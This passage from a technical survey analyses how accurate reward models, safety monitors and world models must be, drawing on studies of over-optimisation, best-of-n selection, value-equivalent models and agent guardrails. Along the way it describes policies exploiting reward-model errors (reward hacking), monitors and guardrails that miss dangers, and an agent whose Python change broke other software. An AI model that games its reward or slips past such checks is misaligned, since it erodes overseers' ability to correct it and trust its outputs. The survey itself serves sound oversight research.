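This is an average of true quality in which an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score. At β = 0.1, answers scored 1 count 2.7 times as much as answers scored 0.9 and 22,000 times as much as answers scored 0. At β = 0.02, they count 148 times as much as answers scored 0.9. Shuffling the scores does not affect how far the policy moves from its starting point, so comparing reward models at the same β is fair.

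The table shows the formula's result for four reward models. "Reversed" means that the reward model orders the answers in that part of the ranking exactly backwards and orders the rest correctly.

| | All correct | Worst tenth reversed | Best tenth reversed | All but the best tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 99% | 99% | 19% |
| Win rate at β = 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.642 |
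| Win rate at β = 0.04 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.925 | 0.893 |
| Win rate at β = 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.919 | 0.974 |
| Win rate at β = 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.990 |

Reversing the ranking within the worst tenth of answers lowers the win rate by about one millionth at β = 0.1, and by even less under heavier training. Reversing it within the best tenth lowers the win rate by 0.01 at β = 0.1 and by 0.06 at β = 0.02. It also causes over-optimisation, as the win rate peaks at about 0.925 and then falls towards 0.9. Both reward models have a ranking accuracy of 99%, because only one pair in a hundred has both answers in the reversed tenth.

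Under heavy training (β = 0.02), a reward model with 19% ranking accuracy gives a better policy than one with 99%, which is strong evidence against relying on average accuracy. The result doesn't hold under lighter training. At β = 0.1, ranking the best answers correctly is not sufficient, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues conclude. The reward model that gets only the top right reaches 0.642, against 0.890 for the one that gets only the top wrong, so a developer who trains lightly still needs a reward model with good average accuracy.

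The theorem also assumes that answers of equal quality get equal scores. Real reward models routinely break this assumption, for example by scoring an answer higher because it contains an apology. The exponential weight falls on answers that the reward model scores highly, including bad answers that it overrates. Labelling only answers that people know to be excellent would miss these overrated answers.

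### Better examples and more examples

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used rubrics instead of an ordinary reward model. GPT-4.1 wrote a weighted checklist for each prompt, a smaller model marked each answer against it, and the score was the weighted share of items the answer satisfied. To refine a rubric, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two answers and asked for criteria that would separate them. In one medical example, two answers gave the same correct diagnosis and tied at 18 points out of 20. GPT-4.1 added criteria, including one requiring the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer did, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

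The pairs of answers came from either a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The researchers then trained the small model Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's answers that GPT-4.1 preferred to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
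|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

Replacing a good pair with a great pair, which tests the effect of better examples alone, added 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points. Going from one great pair to four added 1.6 to 6.7 points, and was the larger gain on three of the four sets of prompts. So the number of examples mattered at least as much as their quality. Zhang and colleagues did not try four good pairs, so we can't tell whether extra examples help only when they come from the highest-scoring answers. Their procedure also picks the two highest-scoring answers in each round, so extra rounds increase the focus on top answers as well as the number of examples.

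The best evidence for the theory comes from measuring the rubrics' accuracy separately on strong and weak answers. On pairs of strong answers, rubrics refined with a great pair agreed with GPT-4.1 45.8% of the time, against 42.2% for rubrics refined with a good pair. (Ties counted as errors, so a figure below 50% does not necessarily mean worse than guessing.) On pairs of weak answers, the rubrics refined with a great pair did slightly worse, at 66.7% against 67.9%, but they still produced the better policy on all four sets of prompts.

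These differences are small for a test on 1,000 prompts. One is also contrary to expectation, because using varied models improved the policy even though it lowered accuracy on strong answers from 49.2% to 47.9%.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that disagreement between the two roles would not affect the comparison. The win rates therefore measure GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, follow the same order: 0.291 for one good pair, 0.316 for one great pair, 0.335 for four and 0.351 for four from varied models. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with one pair, peaked early and then got worse quickly. With four varied pairs, the decline came much later.

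Excellent examples did not help an ordinary reward model in the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 5,000 comparisons between the policy's own answers to health questions, and the resulting policy scored 0.304 on HealthBench. Training the reward model on 5,000 comparisons between Gemini's answers gave 0.280, and using both sets gave 0.303. Using both raised the win rate from 26.8% to 30.7%, so the judge preferred the policy's answers more often even though they were no better medically. Gemini's answers probably didn't help because the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's writing. Such features have little effect on rubric scores. Other researchers have overcome the problem with far more data, up to 20 million examples.

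### Errors that do no harm, or help

Shang and colleagues follow the policy through training, whereas the theorem in *Chasing the Tail* describes only where training ends up. In the simplest version of their model, each answer has a number (a logit) that the policy converts into a probability, and training raises that number at a rate of

(the answer's current probability) × (its score − the policy's average score)

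An answer that scores below the average becomes less likely, however far below it is. If the average is 0.2 and a bad answer gets −0.3 when it should get −0.9, the policy still moves away from it. Such an error is usually harmless unless the answer was really the best one. Errors on answers the policy almost never gives barely matter, because those answers contribute little to the update.

Some reward model errors even speed up learning. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the policy starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, the average reward is −0.62. With correct scores, the logit of the best answer rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and that of the mediocre answer at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The policy soon gives the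 mediocre answer nearly every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the best answer has an advantage of only 0.2. Because this is multiplied by the answer's tiny probability, its logit barely rises.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, only the best answer scores above the average, so training moves the policy directly toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

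The same mechanism can make a middling score for a bad answer harmful if the policy already gives that answer often, because the policy may get stuck on it. This is a different error from scoring a bad answer above the best one, which leads to over-optimisation.

Developers can use this when deciding whether to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two requirements, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. However, a policy that almost never meets both requirements gets almost nothing to learn from an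 all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues cite work in which starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing later did better.

Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy as an alternative to ranking accuracy. It does not count a wrong ordering as an error if every answer that should have ranked lower scores below the policy's average. To test it, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the standard of quality. They checked which measure best predicted how much each policy improved.

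Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary ranking accuracy. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 for both, and in some settings it was negative, so a developer could not rely on either to choose between reward models. Both measures also depend on which comparisons the developer uses. Accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted improvement much less well than accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training.

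Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce did not help consistently. That is surprising if errors on rare answers are harmless. However, the test was mild because the researchers used the average probability per token, which varies much less between answers than the probability of a whole answer does.

### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the second model's scores are all so close to their average that training on them hardly changes the policy.

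Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the training time a policy needs for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the reward model's scores across the answers the policy is likely to give. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. This holds however accurate the reward model is. A reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's usual answers and nearly identical scores to another's, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

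Their main experiment trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with six reward models. One of the six was the true reward with the scores of different answers squeezed closer together but kept in the same order. The researchers put all six on the same overall scale so that the differences between them were not just differences in units. The squeezed reward model, though perfectly accurate, improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that correctly ranked only about 60% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

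The correlation with accuracy is based on only six reward models, and including one designed to be accurate and slow lowers it. More strikingly, for the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, because the learned model's scores were further apart. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models, and in some cases it could fall.

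High variance doesn't make up for inaccuracy. In a second experiment with several policies, a reward model called RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. It also produced the largest rise in score, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. Variance determines how fast the policy changes, but whether the change is an improvement depends on accuracy. Oversight models used only to sort or filter don't have this problem, because spreading out a monitor's scores doesn't affect the results if the threshold is adjusted to match.

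### How rare is rare

Zhang and colleagues prove that errors on a small set of top answers can decide the outcome, while Shang and colleagues prove that errors on rare answers hardly matter. The two results are compatible because what counts as "rare" differs between them by several orders of magnitude.

Shang and colleagues guarantee that training with the wrong scores and training with the right ones lead to nearly the same policy if the starting probability of the wrongly scored answers is at most

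2ε ÷ (Δ × e^(10*B*²*T*))

Here ε is the largest difference between the two policies that the developer will accept, Δ is the size of the largest error, *B* is the maximum length of the vectors that describe the answers, and *T* is the training time (learning rate times number of steps). With ε = 0.01 and Δ = *B* = 1, the limit is about one in a million at *T* = 1 and about four in a hundred billion at *T* = 2. Each further unit of training time divides it by 22,000. An answer above the limit may still be harmless, but the proof does not cover it.

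In *Chasing the Tail*, the answers in question make up a tenth of the starting policy's output. Training raises the share of answers in the top tenth of scores from 10% to 63% at β = 0.1, and to 99% at β = 0.02. Shang and colleagues' result does not cover answers that common. At the end point Zhang and colleagues describe, an answer matters however rare it is, if its score is far enough above the others and β is small enough.

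Real training stops well short of that end point, and a policy can learn only from answers it produces. Zhang and colleagues' main runs drew 16 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, twice over, for a total of 160,000 answers. A habit that shows up in one answer in a thousand would appear about 160 times in that sample, often enough for training to reinforce it. One that shows up in one answer in ten million would probably never appear. These rates are for the starting policy, however. Training can make an answer that was once too rare to appear likely enough to be sampled, which is why the guarantee weakens so quickly with time.

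The decision region for a reward model is made up of answers that the policy gives now, or could plausibly give later in the training run, and that the reward model scores near the top. It moves as the policy changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which developers repeatedly retrained the reward model on fresh human feedback. This slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before. Wang and colleagues tried audits that penalised the policy for unearned reward. For the same expected penalty, frequent audits with mild penalties worked better than rare audits with severe ones.

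### Picking the best of *n* answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-*n* selection, the policy writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so, as Razin and colleagues note, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however close together its scores are.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average quality of the chosen answer as

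∫ *Q*(*u*) *n* *u*^(*n*−1) d*u*, taken from 0 to 1

where *Q*(*u*) is the average true quality of answers whose score is higher than a share *u* of the policy's answers. The weight *n* *u*^(*n*−1) concentrates at the top as *n* grows. With *n* = 64, the chosen answer comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time. For large *n*, this weight is nearly the same as the exponential weight in *Chasing the Tail* with β = 1/*n*. Picking the best of 50 answers with the best tenth reversed gives a win rate of 0.919, just as training at β = 0.02 does.

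When a reward model picks the highest-scoring of *n* samples, a defect confined to the top thousandth of scores affects at most 1% of choices if *n* is 10, but up to 63% if *n* is 1,000. Tests with a small *n* can therefore miss it.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-*n* succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of *n* draws from a bell curve is roughly its mean plus √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, the wrong answers eventually catch up. Setting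 the two maximums equal gives the crossover point:

*n*\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² ÷ (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Yano and colleagues measured these quantities for a reward model called RAMO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Right answers had a mean score of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, and wrong answers had a mean of −4 and a variance of 1.4. The standard deviations are then 0.70 and 1.18, so

*n*\* = exp[1.2² ÷ (2 × 0.483²)] = exp(3.08) ≈ 22

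At *n* = 22, the highest-scoring right and wrong answers both score about −1.06. At *n* = 1,000, the formula gives about −0.20 for the best right answer and about 0.40 for the best wrong one, so the developer would usually keep a wrong answer. More samples would make the result worse, even though right answers still score higher on average.

The figure of 22 is a rough indication of scale, because the crossover is very sensitive to the difference in spread. The same calculation gives about 4 for RAMO on the harder problem set MATH and about 280 for a small Skywork reward model on GSM8K. Where the spreads are nearly equal, it gives far more draws than anyone could make. The formula also doesn't account for how many answers are right. If half of them are, each group has only *n*/2 draws and the crossover doubles to about 44. Real scores aren't reliably bell-shaped either. On MATH answers from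 the language model Pythia-12B, RAMO's scores for right answers passed a standard test for a bell curve on only 47% of problems.

The pattern behind the formula is still common. In about 71% of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, each with 10,000 answers, right answers had a higher average score and wrong answers had a greater spread. Among the cases where accuracy eventually declined, the small Skywork reward model picked a right answer 15.8% of the time with 32 samples and 3.7% with 8,192.

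Yano and colleagues propose stopping early. Their method, which needs no labels, fits two bell curves to the scores during sampling, treats the curve with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops once *n* passes the estimated crossover. In the declining cases, it raised accuracy at the largest budget from 3.7% to 7.9%. Over all problems, accuracy reached 37.3% with or without early stopping, but stopping early saved 28% of the samples. Overall accuracy was 32.6% at 32 samples, so even with thousands of samples, the gains on most problems outweighed the losses on the rest.

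Gui and colleagues found that reward models rarely failed on their highest-scoring answers at ordinary sample sizes. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task (65 combinations), with 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. Only one showed the classic rise and fall in quality as the number of answers to choose from (*n*) grew. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, quality peaked at *n* = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at *n* = 32. For three others, picking the top-scoring answer was worse from the start than picking one at random.

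They also compared two predictors of where a limit on *n* would help: the quality of the top-scoring answers, with an AUROC of 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy, with 0.972. Chance could easily explain the difference. In these data, reward models that judged the top-scoring answers badly usually judged other answers badly too, and ranking accuracy was enough to detect them. But ranking accuracy can miss the problem. In one of their simulations, where scores were noisiest for the worst answers, quality fell as *n* grew even though ranking accuracy was 83%. A test with 32 answers per prompt also cannot rule out the failures that Yano and colleagues saw with thousands.

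## World models: which parts of the future must be predicted correctly

A monitor or a reward model outputs a score for each case, but a world model predicts a whole situation. Most details of that situation make no difference to what anyone should do. For example, a model that predicts the effects of a file command can get the timestamps wrong without affecting a safety gate's decision. But if it predicts a backup that doesn't exist, the gate may allow an irreversible deletion.

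Developers usually train world models to predict the next situation as accurately as possible. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual justification, a bound on the error in a model's estimate of the total reward a policy will earn. Suppose each step earns a reward of at most 1 and counts 1% less than the step before, so the total cannot exceed 100. Even for the policy that collected the training data, the bound on the error is about 14,000 × √ε, where ε is the model's average excess log loss per step. To guarantee an error of at most 1, ε would have to be at most about five billionths. A learned model of a complicated environment is unlikely to come close to that accuracy.

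The bound is a worst case, and real models often do better. But Lambert and others found in 2020 that a model's accuracy often did not correlate with the reward an agent earned by using it. Small errors compound over many steps. A planner that searches for the best predicted outcome also tends to find outcomes the model overrates, much as training against a reward model finds that model's errors.

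### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a requirement that depends on how people will use the model. A value function *v* assigns each state (each possible situation) a number, usually an estimate of the total reward to come. Many planners improve this estimate through repeated one-step updates:

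new *v*(*s*) = average of [*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The average is over the actions the policy might take in state *s* and the states that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update in every state for every policy and value function in those sets. A planner that uses only policies and value functions from these sets will get the same results from either model, even if one describes the world much less accurately.

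Suppose an agent has to free disk space and can either delete old files or compress them. The files are only sometimes backed up, but a simple world model merges the states with and without a backup and always predicts that deleted files can be recovered. The table gives the value of each outcome for two goals, ignoring immediate rewards and the discount.

| Outcome | Only disk space matters | The files matter too |
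|---|---|---|
| Files compressed | 6 | 6 |
| Files deleted, backup exists | 10 | 10 |
| Files deleted, no backup | 10 | −90 |

If only disk space matters, deletion has a value of 10 in either state under both the merged model and the true model, so the merger is harmless. If the files matter too, the merged model still gives deletion a value of 10 when there is no backup, but the true value is −90. The planner then deletes files it should have compressed, for a regret of 96.

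Retraining the merged model for the second goal may not help, because it has to give deletion the same value whether or not a backup exists. If 99% of files have a backup, the correct average is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9, still higher than the 6 for compressing. The planner keeps deleting files that have no backup until somebody gives it a model that separates the two states.

### More goals, fewer acceptable models

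Adding policies or value functions to the sets can only rule models out. If the sets include every policy and every value function, the only acceptable model is the true one, and if the developer's type of model cannot represent the truth, no model is acceptable. Grimm and colleagues also bound how quickly the choice narrows. With *S* states, *A* actions, *m* policies and *k* value functions, none of which duplicates the others, the number of quantities in the model that remain free is at most

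*S* × (*S* × *A* − *m* × *k*)

With 10 states and 2 actions, a complete model has 180 free quantities. Constraining it with two policies (one for each action) and five value functions leaves at most 100 free, and using ten value functions leaves none. With only one policy, up to 100 remain free even with ten value functions, because nothing constrains the predictions for actions that the policy doesn't take. This matters for oversight because a safety gate has to evaluate unusual actions.

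Adding a value function does not always narrow the set of acceptable models, because a model that gives the right updates for two value functions also gives the right updates for any weighted average of them. A new goal adds a requirement only if its value function cannot be reproduced by combining those of the existing goals, as is the case for the goal of keeping the files. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of world-model safety, warn that the rewards and tasks used in training largely determine what such models preserve. To preserve a safety-relevant fact, a developer therefore has to include a value function that depends on it.

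The true model is acceptable for every possible set of goals, which is the best argument for accuracy when nobody knows which goals will matter. When capacity is limited, however, ordinary fitting compromises between all possible goals, so it can miss a model that is exactly right for the known ones. Grimm and colleagues tested this on small tasks such as moving between rooms, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole. Agents did better with value-equivalent models than with ordinary models of the same capacity, especially when capacity was very limited. The tests scored agents on the task's own reward, so they don't measure the harm from leaving a goal out.

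### MuZero and the missing risk

The best-known system of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. MuZero converts what it observes into an internal state, predicts how that state would change under different sequences of actions, and searches for a good sequence. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and choices of action with better estimates obtained from play. It does not require the internal state to match the board or the screen. Grimm and colleagues interpret this training as a form of approximate value equivalence, and suggest that MuZero outperformed similar systems because its training covers many policies and functions.

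*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss used in MuZero can select the wrong model if the model is random, meaning that it gives probabilities to several outcomes and draws one. The loss is the squared difference between the value of the drawn outcome and the value of the actual outcome. On average, it includes the squared error in the model's average value, which training should reduce, but also the variance of the values the model predicts. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model less random than the world.

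For example, suppose an action has a 2% chance of causing harm with a value of −100 and otherwise has a value of 0, and the model can predict only harm or no harm. If the model predicts harm 2% of the time, its prediction is wrong in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92% of cases. Each wrong prediction has a loss of 100² = 10,000, so the average loss is 392. A model that never predicts harm is wrong in only 2% of cases, for an average loss of 200. Training would therefore push the model never to predict harm, and the same holds for any harm with a probability below one half.

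Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several outcomes from the model for the same action, estimating their variance and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, the correct model then has an average loss of 196, slightly lower than the 200 for the model that never predicts harm.

The correction doesn't fix everything, because MuZero also uses this loss to learn its value function. The loss compares the value of a state sampled from the model with the results from the state that really followed, which may be a different state. Training therefore pulls the values of an action's good and bad outcomes towards each other, even if the model is perfect. Subtracting the variance corrects the average value but not the values of individual states, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning the values with a separate, standard loss.

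The original MuZero avoids both problems because its model is deterministic and predicts one outcome for each action. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a deterministic model can give correct one-step values even in a random world. In the example, it would predict a single outcome with a value of −2. That is the correct average, but a human reviewer couldn't tell whether it stood for a small, certain loss or a small chance of a disaster. The correction matters for world models built on language models because they are usually random.

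The corrected loss gave the most accurate values in tests on 1,000 small random problems, except where the environment was nearly deterministic. In harder tests with simulated robots, it clearly improved MuZero-style training for a humanoid but made less difference for a dog.

### A simulator trained to rank policies

A digital twin is a simulator of a particular real system, such as a patient or a factory, that people use to compare plans before trying one. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) proves that if no available model can match the system exactly, the best-fitting model will rank some set of policies wrongly under some reward. The model may still rank the policies a user cares about correctly, but one of the paper's examples shows how easily it can misrank them.

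As in the TaskMet test on picking the most valuable item, the model is a straight line and the true relationship is a cubic curve. Extreme actions in the training data make the best-fitting line slope downwards. The three policies the user wants to compare take only moderate actions, where the curve slopes upwards, so the line ranks them in reverse order.

To find such models, Amad and van der Schaar first estimate from recorded data how much reward each candidate policy would earn, using a standard technique called fitted Q-evaluation. They then train the simulator on a mixture of ordinary prediction error, with a weight of 0.9, and a ranking loss, with a weight of 0.1. The ranking loss is

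1 − average over pairs of [tanh(Δ/α) × tanh(Δ̂/α)]

where Δ is the estimated difference in reward between two policies, Δ̂ is the difference according to the simulator, and tanh is a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1. The constant α sets how sharply it switches. The loss is high when the simulator reverses the order of two policies that differ a lot, and nearly ignores pairs that are almost equal.

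Amad and van der Schaar tested the method on six simulated control tasks with five types of neural network. The average regret from choosing the policy that the simulator ranked highest fell from 4.08 to 1.88, while the squared prediction error rose by 17%. The networks were flexible, so the benefit extends beyond models as crude as a straight line.

However, fitted Q-evaluation alone had lower regret than the new simulator on three of the six tasks, even though the comparison used the best type of network for each task. Much of the simulator's ability to rank policies evidently comes from the estimates it was trained on. The simulator's advantage is that people can inspect the simulated futures and reject a policy for reasons the reward leaves out.

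In a simulated cancer case with five treatment plans, regret fell from 59.6 to 27.0, while prediction error rose by only 2%. On 11 plans not used in training, regret fell from 95.9 to 49.3. This is evidence that the method extends to new policies, but the reward was the same for the new plans, so it isn't evidence that the method extends to new goals.

### Assuming the worst where data are thin

A world model can also run alongside a system and raise an alarm when it predicts danger. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) built monitors of this kind in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, for tasks such as landing a plane while vehicles cross the runway. They used hidden Markov models, which describe a system as moving between states with fixed probabilities while the monitor receives only noisy observations of the current state. Their version gives each probability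 a range instead of a single number, and the range narrows as data accumulate. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with the ranges and its observations.

Suppose the training data contain only a few visits to a state, and the chance of a collision from there could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.3. An ordinary model uses the collision frequency in those few visits, which may well be zero. The monitor with ranges uses the top of the range, 0.3. It can therefore be inaccurate in rare states without missing a danger, but it raises extra alarms.

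Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities but sees the same noisy observations. They plot the miss and false-alarm rates over all alarm thresholds, without a single figure for either. On the small and medium-sized tests, the miss rate was below the ideal monitor's at every threshold, with one exception, and the false-alarm rate was close to the ideal monitor's. The lower miss rate reflects overestimated risk, not better prediction. In a typical test, with two robots, a model without ranges underestimated the risk in almost half of cases, while the model with ranges almost never did. Two methods that learned to predict risk directly from the observations, without a world model, were much less accurate.

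The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the researchers hid some of the variables that determine what happens next. The caution covers only uncertainty about probabilities, so it does not help if the model lacks a relevant state. The method also scaled poorly, and no monitor came close to the ideal one on the two largest problems, which had over 10,000 states.

### Predicting consequences instead of screens

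A desktop computer has too many possible states to list, so the guardrail in *SafePred* has a language model describe in words what a proposed action would change on the screen and how it would affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an irreversible obstacle. The language model then checks these consequences against a list of safety policies. If it finds a violation, the agent receives an explanation and must revise its action and plan.

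In one case, an agent changed the computer's main Python version to try to get a project running. A guardrail that checked only the action itself would probably have allowed it as a harmless upgrade, but the change broke other software that depended on the old version.

*SafePred* tests its guardrail on 100 computer tasks from two categories of the benchmark OS-Harm, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the agent itself. With the guardrail, the agent complied with the safety policies in 99% of tasks and completed 35%, compared with 87% and 22% without a guardrail. With HarmonyGuard, which judges actions without predicting their consequences, it complied in 93% and completed 24%. On a second benchmark, WASP, which tests prompt injection, compliance was 97.6% with *SafePred* and 92.9% with HarmonyGuard.

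These results are weaker evidence for long-term prediction than they seem. Judging by the percentages, 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks. The agent complied with the policies in 41 of them without any guardrail and in all 44 with *SafePred*. *SafePred* reports a completion rate of 35% for these tasks, but that appears to be the figure for all 100. Subtracting the completed tasks with short-term risks leaves 11 with long-term risks, compared with 10 without a guardrail and three with HarmonyGuard.

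Much of the benefit may come from the advice the agent receives rather than from better detection. When several guardrails labeled recorded actions as safe or unsafe, *SafePred* was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. *SafePred*'s false-positive rate was 4.5%, compared with 2.5% for a general safety model that makes no predictions. The quality of the predictor also matters. When smaller language models made the predictions, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without a guardrail, because those models often misclassified reasonable exploration as a serious risk.

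### Unlikely futures that change the action

A world model that predicts only the likeliest future can be right nearly every time and still be unsafe. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, give the example of a car turning left across traffic. The way is most likely clear, but a pedestrian might step out from behind an obstruction. They argue that the model should represent any credible future, even an unlikely one, that would change which actions are possible, acceptable or recoverable.

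They also propose removing a possible future from the model to test whether the choice of action changes. Suppose waiting has a penalty of 2, a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and the chance of a pedestrian is 1%. Turning now has an expected penalty of 10, so the car should wait. Without the pedestrian, turning has no penalty and the car would go, so this future has to stay in the model. The model can leave out a 30% chance that a parked car across the junction switches on its lights, because the turning car would wait either way. The result can depend on which other futures receive the removed probability, so Ma and colleagues require the tester to specify that.

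The test works only on futures that somebody has already thought of. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that if a model never represents a hazard, no later risk score can recover it. They suggest drawing possible hazards from current observations, past near misses and language model output. They would then require evidence of how likely each hazard is, because a model can generate any number of imaginary ones.

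The paper is a proposal without experiments, and nobody yet knows whether a car with such a model would drive more safely or just wait more often. Its proposed measures would at least distinguish between the two, because they count both the unsafe actions that the system accepts and the unnecessary delays.

### Learning the facts or learning the verdict

Some safety rules are simple enough to write down. A car's planned path is unsafe if it overlaps another vehicle or leaves the drivable area, and a program can check this with geometry once it has the positions of both. *DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh et al., 2026) therefore trains a network to predict only what this rule needs from camera images, which is a map of the drivable area and a series of maps of where vehicles will be. A fixed program then simulates the car along each candidate path and checks the car's four corners and centre against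 the maps. If the default path fails or passes too close to a hazard, the system generates a second path and switches to it if the program rates it as clearly safer.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a learned verdict would work better than the fixed rule. They gave a second network the same predicted maps and candidate paths, plus 66,385 examples labelled by an official driving evaluator. The learned verdict scored 0.01 points lower than the fixed rule on a 100-point driving score, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 lower to 0.14 higher. They varied the number of labels in a separate comparison with a larger sampling budget. The table shows the improvement over driving without a check.

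| Source of the verdict | Labelled examples | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | about 3,300 | 0.00 |
| Learned | about 6,600 | 0.07 |
| Learned | about 16,600 | 0.17 |
| Learned | about 33,200 | 0.33 |
| Learned | 66,385 | 0.27 |
| Fixed rule | none | 0.35 |

With enough labels, the learned verdict was about as good as the rule, so the reasons to prefer the rule are that it needs no labelled verdicts and that people can read it. Networks that evaluated paths directly from camera features, without a map, also did about as well. In a matched test, they improved the score by up to 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the rule.

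All these improvements are small because the car already scored 90.7 without a check. The rule helped more during training. Yu and colleagues applied it to the true maps and taught the driving model to prefer paths that passed, which raised the score by 0.92. Checking the trained model's paths against predicted maps then added nothing measurable, while checking them against the true maps added 0.08. So the remaining errors at that stage came mainly from the predicted maps. Their estimates of the distance from the edge of the drivable area were off by half a metre on average, which is more than the 0.4-metre margin that triggers a second path.

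A fixed rule can also make mistakes even with correct inputs. Yu and colleagues tested their rule with the true maps on 5,300 paths from difficult scenes. It caught only 63% of the paths that left the drivable area and 79% of the collisions, as judged by the official evaluator, though it rarely raised a false alarm. One likely reason is that the rule checks five points on a coarse grid, so it can miss an object that touches the side of the car between two corners. Checking more points on a finer grid might catch more violations without new training labels.

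Even when facts are separated from verdicts, someone must still decide what to predict accurately. The rule determines which facts the model must learn, and a prediction error matters only if it changes whether a path passes. But the separation makes it easier to change goals in some cases. In the disk-space example, a model that predicts whether a backup exists can serve both goals with only a change of rule, unlike a model that predicts a single value for disk space.

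The approach covers fewer decisions than learned verdicts do. Yu and colleagues cover only collisions and the drivable area; a rule about traffic lights would need a model that also predicts their colour. For many decisions about AI agents, nobody can write down a rule. A program can check whether a file has a backup or whether a report contains a known customer's name, but not whether an answer would help someone plan an attack. An agent's safety gate could apply clear rules where they exist and leave the remaining cases to a learned monitor, which would then need labels only for those cases.

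## When the cases that matter change after training

The strongest argument for broad accuracy is that labelling only the cases that matter now is risky, because different cases may matter later. Errors on cases that don't affect safety decisions are harmless only while three premises hold: the inputs keep the distribution they had in training, the AI system under oversight stays the same, and nobody selects inputs for their effect on the monitor. If any premise fails, cases that hardly counted in training can become common, and a monitor trained to be accurate only where decisions depend on it may be least accurate on them. Developers seldom know in advance what will change, so on this argument they should aim for accuracy everywhere.

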